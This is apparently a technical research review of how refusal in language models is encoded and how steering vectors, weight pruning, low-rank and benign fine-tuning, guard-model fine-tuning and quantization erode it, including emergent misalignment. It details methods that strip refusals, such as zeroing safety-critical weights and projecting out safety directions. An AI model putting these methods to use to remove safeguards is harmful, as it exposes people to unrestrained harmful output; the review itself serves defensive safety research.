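This doesn't refute the multiple-choice results, because the measure of separation ignores the spread within each group. Bas and Novak also describe it inconsistently, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in how strongly the examples showed the trait. Coherence under steering averaged only 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 when they asked the model to adopt the behaviour, so a low score may reflect incoherent text as much as a poor vector.

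*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same separability index as Braun, which divides by the spread. It examined which of 22 layers to steer at, for five behaviours in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. For multiple-choice questions, the best of the three most separable layers achieved a median of 97% of the gain available from the best layer overall. In free text the median was 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the activations. Separability therefore still helps in free text, but the paper compared layers within each behaviour, not different behaviours.

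Predicting individual replies was much less successful. Hundia and colleagues tested whether a reply's position along the steering direction predicted whether it showed the behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, it did so almost perfectly for the three most separable behaviours and hardly at all for the other two. The results for free text were inconsistent.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer an explanation. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so a model with more concepts than that must let some of them overlap. Steering towards one concept then also pushes others, which can help or hinder the steering. The outcome depends on the prompt's mixture of concepts, which can't be determined from the difference between two activations. Two vectors at the same angle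 to the ideal direction can therefore have opposite effects on the same prompt. If this is right, average steerability can be predictable even when individual results are not.

### Steering for other traits can weaken refusal

Because of this overlap, a developer can also weaken refusal by accident. Adding λμ shifts the component along the refusal direction r̂ by λ(μ·r̂), whatever trait μ is for. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Under a simple jailbreak, the cosine between μ and r̂ correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with the change in attack success per unit of steering in five of the models. The smallest model showed no clear relation.

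Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried two ways to remove this side effect. One was to remove μ's component along the usual refusal direction. The other was to learn a direction whose removal from μ restores refusal, while limiting over-refusal and any loss of the intended effect. They steered three models for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, and tested each under seven conditions, with and without jailbreaks. The table gives average attack success rates, with the worst case in brackets.

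| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Usual refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the usual difference-in-means direction helped little, except in Qwen2.5-14B. Removing the learned direction brought attack success close to or below the unsteered level, and the vectors kept on average 88% to 113% of their intended effect. So the difference in means misses much of what makes these vectors unsafe. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering either towards or away from a trait often raised attack success. Overlap with a single refusal direction can't easily explain that, because reversing a vector that weakens refusal should strengthen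 it. Other directions may be involved, or strong steering may disrupt the model.

Li and Kasneci also removed two, four and eight learned directions from the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing two directions lowered attack success by 8.7 points, compared with 6.8 for one, but more than halved the intended effect. Removing four or eight brought no benefit. They take this as support for using one direction. But the comparison can't measure how many dimensions refusal has, because removing any number of directions from a single vector μ subtracts one vector w, the part of μ that lies in their span. Removing only the direction of w subtracts the same vector, so one direction can always match eight, and the differences must come from the search for directions.

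## Fine-tuning attacks and the rank of weight changes

In ablation and steering, the attacker chooses which activation directions to change, but a fine-tuning attack may leave the refusal direction unchanged. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore depends on how the weights produce refusal, as well as on how many activation directions represent it.

### Safety in a small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama 2 chat models for the weights that refusal depends on. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would change the loss on refusals and on ordinary replies, then zeroed weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary replies. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, while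 average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

Their other method removes directions from the output of each weight matrix W. They recorded the matrix's outputs during refusals and during ordinary replies, and used singular value decomposition to find the strongest output directions in each case. If Πs projects onto the strongest safety directions and Πu onto the strongest utility directions, the edit is

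W′ = W − (I − Πu) Πs W

The factor I − Πu protects the part of the safety directions that overlaps with the utility directions. When Wei and colleagues removed six safety directions per matrix and protected 96 utility directions, the model complied with 71% of harmful requests and its accuracy stayed at 58%. Without that protection, removing a single safety direction per matrix cut accuracy to 38%.

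If refusal depends on so few weights, freezing them during fine-tuning might protect it. Wei and colleagues tested this with harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. After training on 10 examples, attack success was 53% with nothing frozen and 23% with the top two thirds of safety weights frozen. After 100 examples, it was 94% and 89%, and freezing half of the safety weights made no difference, so fine-tuning evidently weakened refusal by changing other weights.

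### One direction, many weights

A behaviour with one activation direction can still depend on a huge number of weights. The component along the refusal direction after layer L is its starting value plus every layer's contribution:

r̂·h_L = r̂·h₀ + r̂·(update 1) + … + r̂·(update L)

A matrix W that writes into the stream contributes r̂ᵀWx for an input x. The direction r̂ may be the same in every layer, but the row r̂ᵀW is different for each matrix, and x depends on all the weights before it. Fine-tuning can lower the sum of the contributions by changing any of these weights.

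Many attacks and defences use low-rank adapters, which keep W fixed and train only a change of the form

ΔW = B Aᵀ

where A and B have r columns each, so the rank of ΔW is at most r. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Coalson and Hong trained their models with such adapters. At rank one, the adapter adds (A·x)B to the output: A determines how strongly it responds to the input, and B the direction in which it writes.

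In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) used rank-one adapters to test how many different weight changes can undo refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. They set one of each adapter's two vectors at random, froze it, and trained only the other on data that included harmful examples. All eight attempts worked, with more than 65% of replies to new harmful requests judged harmful. The eight weight changes were nearly orthogonal, with an absolute cosine below 0.01 between any two. Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in weight space, so a defence can't block them one at a time.

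The eight weight changes may still have had the same effect on the activations. The cosine between two rank-one changes is

cos(B₁A₁ᵀ, B₂A₂ᵀ) = cos(B₁, B₂) × cos(A₁, A₂)

Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so the second factor is close to zero whatever B₁ and B₂ are. All eight adapters could therefore have written along the same direction. If the inputs to a matrix have a large component in common, A·x is similar for every prompt, and the adapter adds a nearly constant vector, much like steering.

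This suggests that redundancy is a weak defence against fine-tuning. If later layers add up the components, fine-tuning can learn to push along a single direction strongly enough to outweigh all of them, as steering does.

The size of the weight change does not predict the damage any better. Lu and colleagues also trained a model on harmful data with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from those weights stayed at about 0.9. Harmless fine-tuning moved the weights more than twice as far.

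### Strengthening the leading directions

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, studied the weights that safety training changes. They subtracted each matrix of the base model from the same matrix in the aligned model and split the difference into singular components:

ΔW_align = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has rank one, responds to inputs along v, and writes along u with strength s. Perin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 65,600 pairs of better and worse replies, which brought its attack success rate to zero. Adding only the six strongest terms of each matrix's change to the base model had the same effect. In their other models, three were enough. They call the number of terms needed the "effective rank", which is another meaning of that phrase.

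To find out what fine-tuning does to these components, they measured the leading directions' share of the weight change before and after:

R_align = ‖P_k ΔW_align‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖

R_ft = ‖P_k (ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖

Here P_k projects onto the span of u₁ to u_k, and ΔW_ft is the weight change from fine-tuning. The table gives the results for k = 10 after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

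| Safety training examples | R_align | R_ft | R_ft / R_align | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.431 | 0.170 | 0.39 | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.45 | 32% |
| 45,000 | 0.471 | 0.219 | 0.46 | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.56 | 15% |

Models whose leading directions kept more of their share also kept more of their refusal behaviour. But there are only four models, and they differ in how much safety training they had. The 53% figure is also uncertain, since the paper reports 47% and 33% for the same model elsewhere.

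Perin and colleagues take the falling share as a sign that fine-tuning erodes the safety directions, but dilution could also lower it. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the leading directions unchanged and adds a change of the same size as ΔW_align, at right angles to it. The numerator stays the same and the denominator grows by a factor of √2, so the ratio falls to 0.71 of its original value even though nothing has eroded. *AsFT* (2025) found that harmful fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B mostly moves the weights at right angles to the alignment change. That fits dilution, although in a space with billions of dimensions almost any two changes are nearly perpendicular.

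The defence, low-rank extrapolation or LoX, exaggerates the leading part of the safety training:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + α P_k ΔW_align

This multiplies the k largest singular values by 1 + α, or 2.25 at the usual setting of α = 1.25. It needs only the weights of the base and aligned models, with no further training. The next table shows attack success rates for the Llama 2 model with the most safety training, after five kinds of fine-tuning.

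| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| Everyday instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples of absolute obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |

LoX strengthens directions that are already strong and adds no new ones, so it lowers the stable rank of the weight change or leaves it the same. For example, singular values of 2, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 6/4 = 1.5. Multiplying the largest by 2.25 gives 4.5, 1 and 1, which lowers the stable rank to 1.10. Extrapolating every direction also protected the model less than extrapolating only the first 6 or 100. The most likely explanation for LoX's protection is that it widens the margin. In the threshold example, multiplying a total of 10 by 2.25 gives 22.5, so fine-tuning has to remove much more before the total drops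 below 9.

The benefit of LoX is uneven. With LoX, the obedience attack succeeded 12%, 38% and 77% of the time in its three runs. On the Llama 2 model with the least safety training, LoX raised this attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%, and it hardly helped Mistral 7B after training on Alpaca. LoX also lowered the helpfulness score of the best-trained Llama 2 model from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5 before any attack.

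### Do these directions belong to safety alone?

If the leading directions held only safety, a developer could protect safety by restricting fine-tuning to harmless directions. SafeLoRA, a defence described in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), takes this approach. If an adapter's update differs too much from a subspace derived from the alignment change, SafeLoRA projects the update onto that subspace.

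In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned aligned models on mathematics or on harmful replies, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the leading directions of ΔW_align. For both kinds of change, that part held about as much of the squared length as the part in the same number of random directions. But keeping the leading directions preserved more of both the mathematical improvement and the harmfulness than keeping the random ones. The leading directions seem to strongly affect whatever the model learns.

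In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the leading directions from the resulting weight change. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. But the mixed data had raised harmfulness in Qwen2.5-7B only from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the test had little room to show a difference.

The third experiment compared the weight changes from different kinds of training. Safety training and harmful fine-tuning have opposite effects on safety, so if a safety subspace existed, their weight changes should overlap in it. Instead, the largest overlap was between harmful and mathematical fine-tuning. Some of that overlap may arise because both start from the aligned model.

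In the last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues recorded activations for 5,000 prompts from each of three data sets, one mathematical and two harmful, and compared the strongest directions. The harmful sets sometimes overlapped more with the mathematical set than with each other. But such overlap doesn't rule out a refusal direction. In the toy example from the beginning, the harmful activations (5, 6) and (3, 4) span the whole plane, and so do the harmless ones (2, 0) and (0, 2). The difference in means separates the two groups perfectly even though their subspaces overlap completely.

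Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and that no linear subspace is specific to safety. This is compatible with LoX's finding that a few leading directions matter for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether those directions matter *only* for safety, and LoX makes models less helpful, which suggests that they don't.

The broader conclusion conflicts with other evidence. Wei and colleagues removed most refusals without lowering accuracy once they protected the utility directions, and abliteration often does much the same by removing one direction. Ponkshe and colleagues looked mainly at the strongest directions of weight changes and activations, which would not include a direction that controls refusal but accounts for little of the total variation.

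### Curvature and the number of sensitive directions

A different approach is to ask which small weight changes would hurt refusal most. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use the Fisher information matrix F for this. It is the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of a reply's log-probability with respect to the weights. If the model starts out optimal for safety, a small weight change Δθ causes a loss of about

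½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

A weight change of length η in a random direction causes an expected loss of η² Tr(F)/2n, where n is the number of weights and Tr(F) is the sum of F's eigenvalues. The most damaging change of the same length causes a loss of η²λ₁/2, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. The ratio Tr(F)/λ₁ is the stable rank of the matrix of gradients. If a developer could raise this stable rank while keeping Tr(F) fixed, the worst change would do less damage, but a random change would do the same damage on average.

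Fine-tuning lies somewhere between the two. In a model with billions of weights, harmless fine-tuning should start out almost perpendicular to the few sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues prove that the curvature of the new task's loss can then bend the path towards them. Under their assumptions, movement into the sensitive directions early in training grows at least as fast as the square of training time t. The damage depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. If it grew at exactly this rate, doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 16.

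*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how concentrated this sensitivity is. The strongest direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured total for refusals and 27.1% for answers to science questions, corresponding to stable ranks of roughly 2.0 and 3.7. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised attack success from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on the science questions fell by about 10%. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to refusal's reliance on a low-rank pathway near the output.

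The wording of the replies could explain the concentration just as well. Refusals resemble each other much more than answers to science questions do, and similar refusals produce nearly parallel gradients, by Labunets' argument. Guo and colleagues also measured the concentration in a baseline model, before the safety training whose collapse they wanted to explain.

They also found that fine-tuning increased the largest eigenvalue for refusals 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers. This may be a result of the collapse, because the gradient is small when a model assigns a high probability to refusing and tends to grow when that probability falls, whatever the cause.

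### Guard models

Guard models are classifiers that screen the requests sent to other models. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. The researchers suggest that guard models are efficient but brittle because they concentrate safety in a few directions. The table gives results on 20 harmful prompts. The drift ratio is the length of the activation change within a 32-dimensional "safety subspace", divided by the length of the whole change.

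| Guard model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Unclear replies after | Drift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85% | 0% | 100% | 0.77 |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% | 5% | 90% | 0.65 |
| LlamaGuard 8B | 5% | 15% | 75% | 0.51 |

Granite Guardian has the highest drift ratio and lost the most refusal, which is the main evidence for the hypothesis. But Hossain and colleagues used a 32-dimensional subspace for every model, so they did not measure how concentrated safety was before fine-tuning. The subspace also includes the main variation within each group of prompts, much of which may be unrelated to safety.

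Granite Guardian seems to have broken down entirely. Its replies became incoherent, and it didn't comply with any of the harmful prompts. After fine-tuning, the distance between its average harmful and harmless activations was 0.00, and so was the cosine between its new and old activations. A numerical failure that set every activation to zero would give these values. The drift ratio of 0.77 would then describe only the original activations.

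The evidence for WildGuard is better. In a separate test on four sets of harmful prompts, its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. When Hossain and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on activation changes inside the safety subspace, the rate was only 3.6%. The penalty hardly reduced those changes (17.17 with it, 17.21 without), so it is unclear why it worked. Protecting a chosen subspace can apparently help, but the study doesn't show that a model with more safety directions would need less protection.

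### How few dimensions an unwanted behaviour needs

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This is useful evidence about fine-tuning attacks because an attacker only needs to add one unwanted behaviour that outweighs refusal.

A weight change of very low rank seems to be enough to cause misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an earlier set-up that produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a causal test in activation space. Ordinary narrow fine-tuning made 27.7% of replies misaligned, but no replies were misaligned when the researchers projected one subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. Adding the subspace's signal to the original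 model caused misalignment without any fine-tuning, and higher doses caused more.

Applying the same projection to the weight gradients changed nothing. It may only have stopped the trained weights from writing directly into the subspace. They could still write along other directions, which later layers turned into the same signal. A defence that restricts weight changes can therefore fail even when it is based on the right activation directions.

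*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that ten directions accounted for 60% to 70% of the variance in activations from misaligned replies. As with refusal, a count based on variance doesn't show how many of those directions the behaviour depends on.

Adapter rank is a poor predictor of how much misalignment fine-tuning causes. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that rank-one adapters caused more misalignment than rank-64 ones in Qwen2.5-32B whenever both learned the task, but rank made little difference in two smaller models. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found the opposite trend, with misalignment rising steadily as rank increased from 4 to 128. The activations moved in much the same direction regardless of rank, so rank may mostly affect how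 far training moves the model along that direction. The first paper also interprets its result as an effect of dose, because its adapters of different rank had not fitted the training data equally well.

### Has anyone varied the dimension of refusal?

No published study appears to have changed only the number of directions that refusal uses and then measured resistance to fine-tuning. Labunets raised the stable rank of refusal but tested the models only against ablation.

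The closest comparison is in an appendix to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026). HARC trains a model so that harmful prompts activate two directions together, one for recognising harm and one for refusing. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different defences on harmful examples. HARC's protection was gone after about 160 examples. Circuit Breakers, which changes the activations more broadly, kept some protection until about 400. RepBend never failed, but it refused nearly everything even before the fine-tuning. Chua and colleagues argue that HARC is easier to undo because it changes only a low-dimensional region.

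One reason to doubt this is that, in their own results, ordinary training on refusals also lost its effect after about 160 examples, even though it isn't restricted to two directions. The defences also differ in their objectives, training data and target layers, any of which could explain why Circuit Breakers lasted longer.

Models with weaker safety can even have a higher dimension. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranked ordinary training examples by how much they were likely to degrade safety. Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 most damaging examples had a higher effective rank on harmful prompts than ones fine-tuned on the 1,000 least damaging, especially in deeper layers. This may be because the damaged models answered more of the prompts, and answers vary more than refusals do.

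Labunets' method would make a direct test fairly easy. A researcher could train copies of a model on refusals with 1 to 16 different openings, match the copies for how strongly they refuse, and fine-tune them all on the same harmful examples. If a higher dimension protects against fine-tuning, the copies with more varied refusals should need more examples before they comply.

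## Quantization: undirected error and low-rank behaviour

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to serve a goal, even if that goal is unrelated to refusal, whereas the rounding error from quantization is normally undirected. An attacker who ablates one direction can choose the strongest and remove up to a fraction 1/sr(M) of the refusal shifts' squared length. Error spread evenly across all directions isn't concentrated on the strongest one, so concentrating refusal in a few directions might protect it from such error.

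### Where the error comes from

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rounding of a number x as

Q(x) = s · round((x − z) / s) + z

where s is the gap between neighbouring allowed values and z is an offset. The error is at most s/2, and if it is spread evenly over the gap, its variance is s²/12. With b bits and numbers that span a range R, the gap is R/(2ᵇ − 1), so each bit removed roughly doubles the gap and quadruples the variance.

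Developers can round weights, activations or the KV cache. They round the weights once, which changes the model in the same way for every prompt. Activations are rounded again for each token, so the error depends on the input. The KV cache holds a key and a value for every earlier token. Attention compares the current token with the keys to calculate a weight for each earlier token, then uses those weights to average the values. An error in a key therefore changes the weights, while an error in a value changes the content being averaged.

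When coordinates, or channels, share a gap s, a wide range in one can erase differences in another. Suppose that at 3 bits one channel ranges from 0 to 70, so the eight allowed values are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 70. If another channel with the same gap is 1 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones, both values round to 0. With its own gap of 1, which covers 0 to 7, that channel would keep both values exactly.

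### What purely random error would do

A short derivation shows how the number of directions should matter, though it describes an idealised model and is not a finding about real ones. Suppose rounding adds an error ε to an activation with d coordinates. Its average is zero, its variance is σ² in every coordinate, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The expected squared length of ε is dσ². Along any single direction it is σ², so an r-dimensional subspace receives rσ², a share of r/d. If the refusal signal in that subspace has squared length S, then

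signal-to-noise ratio = S / (rσ²)

With S fixed, the ratio falls as r grows. For example, with d = 4,096, σ = 0.1 and S = 1, and the signal divided equally among r directions, the total error has an expected squared length of about 41, far more than the signal, but the expected squared error along any one direction is only 0.01. The table assumes normally distributed errors. In one version of the model, refusal requires every direction to keep at least half its usual component. In the other, later layers add up the components, and refusal requires at least half the usual total.

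| Directions | Signal along each | Signal-to-noise ratio | Refusals lost if every direction must hold | Refusals lost if later layers add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 4 | 0.5 | 25 | 2.5% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 25 | 0.2 | 4 | 99% | 1 in 3.5 million |

Concentrating refusal in fewer directions helps a great deal if the model needs every direction to refuse. It makes no difference if the model adds the directions up, because the total signal and its error both grow with the square root of the number of directions. If one direction at half strength were enough for a refusal, error would almost never stop the model from refusing harmful prompts. But the model would also refuse harmless prompts whenever error alone pushed any direction past half strength, which would happen for 2.5% of those prompts with four directions and 99% with 25.

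Model B from the five-axis example has more random error because of its higher stable rank, even if later layers add up the axes. Each harmful prompt shifts the activation by 10 along one axis, but that axis varies between prompts, so the later layers have to read all five. The total is 10, with an error of √5 σ. If every prompt used the same axis, the later layers could read that axis alone and the error would be only σ. The variety between prompts that limits what ablation can remove therefore also increases the random error.

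All of this assumes that the error is equally large in every direction and unrelated to the signal, and that S stays fixed. Training that spreads refusal over more directions could also strengthen refusal, which might outweigh the extra error.

When later layers add up their inputs, only the margin and the size of the error determine whether rounding changes a decision. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested a rule based on these two quantities on reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models on the scores. If two replies differ in score by m and rounding adds normally distributed error of size σ to the difference, the preference reverses with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rule's predictions closely matched the results for six reward models rounded to 4 bits, but they failed for some language models used as judges.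 For Qwen2.5-3B, the rule predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

### The refusal direction can survive while refusals disappear

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how far compression moves the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using the difference in means to estimate the direction. The cosine between the old and new directions was at least 0.99 after two common kinds of quantization, and between 0.34 and 0.90 after pruning, which sets the weights judged least important to zero. One direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model.

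Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this explains why quantized models stay safer than pruned ones. But they measured attack success only for the original and pruned models, and relied on earlier work for the safety of quantized ones. Among the pruned models, the cosine predicted safety poorly. Two kinds of pruning moved Llama 2's direction about equally far (cosines of 0.34 and 0.35), but the model complied with 60% of plain harmful requests after one and 17% after the other, compared with 16% before pruning.

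The low cosines may also overstate the change, because in most pruned models the selected direction came from a different token position than in the original. In the only pruned model where the layer and position stayed the same, the cosine was 0.90.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) gives strong evidence that a model can keep its refusal direction and still lose most of its refusals. The audit compared 45 quantized versions of six models, none above the 7-billion-parameter class, with their originals or the least compressed version available. It measured the refusal direction in the versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. The cosine similarity with the original direction stayed above 0.97 in all of them, including those that had lost most of their refusals. The table gives some of the worst cases,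 in percentage points. BERTScore, the quality score, measures how close a reply's meaning is to a reference answer.

| Model and method | Change in quality | Change in refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A developer who checked only quality would have approved all five. In total, nine versions lost at least ten points of refusal while quality fell by less than two points or rose. Seven of these were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. When a second judge model relabelled 11,470 replies, the same versions counted as dangerous. Kadadekar also tested 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. Every pairing correlated positively in some models and negatively in others, so none of the quality measures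 could replace a safety test.

The versions that lost more refusals also tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways (an absolute correlation of 0.78). In Labunets' experiments, training on varied openings was associated with more robust refusal, but here the variety seems to be a symptom of damage. A higher stable rank after rounding could therefore indicate damage.

### Rounding stored keys and values

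*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* offers a geometric explanation for lost refusals. It argues that safety occupies a low-dimensional subspace that is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding error than the activation as a whole. The proof behind this claim compares two signal-to-noise ratios:

ratio for the whole activation / ratio for the subspace = (r/d) × (‖h‖² / squared length of h in the subspace)

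If the signal in the subspace is held fixed, this factor grows with r, as derived above, so low dimension by itself reduces vulnerability. The paper acknowledges that dimension alone is not the cause and attributes the vulnerability to a weak signal, but it assumes the signal is weak without measuring it. A single direction among 4,096 would be 100 times more vulnerable only if it held about 0.00024% of the activation's squared length, a hundredth of the average direction's share. Such a small share would be surprising for a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts so well, although a few outlier channels can raise the average a lot.

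The paper measures the error directly in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B under 3-bit rounding. At the layer where rounding did the most harm, the error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times larger in Qwen (7.50 against 0.91). Most of this difference comes from the total error, which was 4.5 times larger in Qwen (131.7 against 29.2) because outlier channels widened the spacing between allowed values. The share of the error's length that lay along the refusal direction differed much less, at 5.7% in Qwen and 3.1% in Mistral.

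It is unclear whether either share is above chance, because the two vectors come from different spaces. The refusal direction came from the residual stream, which has 3,584 coordinates in Qwen, while the error came from the stored keys and values, where a key has only 512. The paper doesn't explain how the two were multiplied. Random error would have an average absolute cosine of about 1.3% with a given direction in 3,584 dimensions and 3.5% in 512, so Qwen's 5.7% is about four times chance in the larger space but less than twice chance in the smaller one. The refusal direction also came from Qwen's first layer, where the final token has attended to the rest of the prompt only once, and the paper doesn't test whether this direction controls refusal.

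The behavioural results are more informative. The table shows the share of original refusals that turned into compliance when the whole cache was rounded. Rotation mixes the channels before rounding, so no channel stands out and the error spreads more evenly.

| Model | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 58.1% | 42.1% |
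| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 80.2% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 80.2% | 92.4% |

In three of the four models, much of the damage at 2 bits evidently came from outliers rather than from the number of bits alone. Ordinary rounding error is therefore far from the even, random error assumed in the derivation. This unevenness could matter for refusal because error in the large coordinates of the refusal direction is likely to matter much more than error in the small ones. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports that steering with only the small coordinates, which made up 45% to 60% of the residual stream, produced less than 15% of the full effect in all four models tested.

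In Qwen, rounding only the keys to 4 bits eliminated 92.2% of refusals, while rounding only the values eliminated 0.6%. The model's attention was mostly going to the wrong tokens. The derivation doesn't cover this kind of error, because it adds error directly to the refusal signal. Qwen's general performance also collapsed, with perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, already up about 1,800-fold at 6 bits. Mistral is a better example of a loss specific to refusal, since its perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits.

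The paper describes safety as "concentrated" in Qwen and "distributed" in Mistral, referring to how it is spread across layers. In Qwen, rounding a single layer to 3 bits destroyed 82.9% of refusals at the first layer and 56.3% at the last, but at most 1.6% at any other. In Mistral, rounding a single layer destroyed more than 10% of refusals at 11 of the 32 layers. Neither pattern indicates how many directions refusal uses within a layer.

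### Rounding compared with random error of the same size

Kaya tested whether 4-bit rounding of the weights affects refusal differently from random error. Rounding a weight matrix W to Q(W) introduces the error E = Q(W) − W. Kaya built models with the opposite error, using weights W − E, and six models with random errors of the same size. Kaya made three of these six by shuffling the values of E within small groups of weights, and the other three by replacing E with normally distributed noise.

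The comparison used the two models whose refusals changed after rounding. Qwen2.5-3B received the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and Llama-3.2-3B received jailbreak prompts. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful or compliant replies.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
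| Real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The real error changed behaviour in a way that random error on average did not, and reversing its sign reversed the estimated effect. Neither reversed effect was statistically significant alone, but both differed clearly from those of the real error. Scaling the error from −1 to 2 times its size changed behaviour almost in proportion. With the error at half size, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although its predictions on ordinary text hardly changed. In a third model, Qwen3-4B, rounding had no significant effect.

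Quantization error can shift safety behaviour systematically because every prompt passes through the same rounded weights. The error can push all prompts the same way, much like steering, whereas the derivation draws a new error for each prompt. Random weight errors can also do this. Individual random errors changed Llama's compliance by anything from −7.3 to +6.5 points, although the average change was close to zero.

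Movement along the refusal direction doesn't fully explain the push. The real error lowered Qwen's average component along that direction by 0.80, as expected in a model that complies more. But one of the random errors lowered the component by 0.66 without making the model more compliant. On jailbreak prompts, the real error lowered it by 1.42, yet Qwen's behaviour did not change significantly.

The size of a refusal's margin may be a better predictor than the number of directions. Kaya cites a comparison by Razan and Shivam in which the refusals with the smallest margins in the original model were the ones that broke under 4-bit rounding. Treating the rounding error as evenly spread random noise predicted too few of these failures.

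### Nobody has tested rank against quantization

No published study seems to have measured whether models with higher-rank refusal lose more or less of it when rounded. The available results make rank unlikely to be the main explanation, because rank is a property of the original model and can't explain why different ways of rounding the same model have such different effects. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ changed the refusal rate by up to 57 points, while Q4_K_M, another format of roughly 4 bits, never changed it by more than three. These rates are based on a judge model's labels, a different measure from the one in the table above. In Kaya's study, AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and Q4_K_M reproduced neither.

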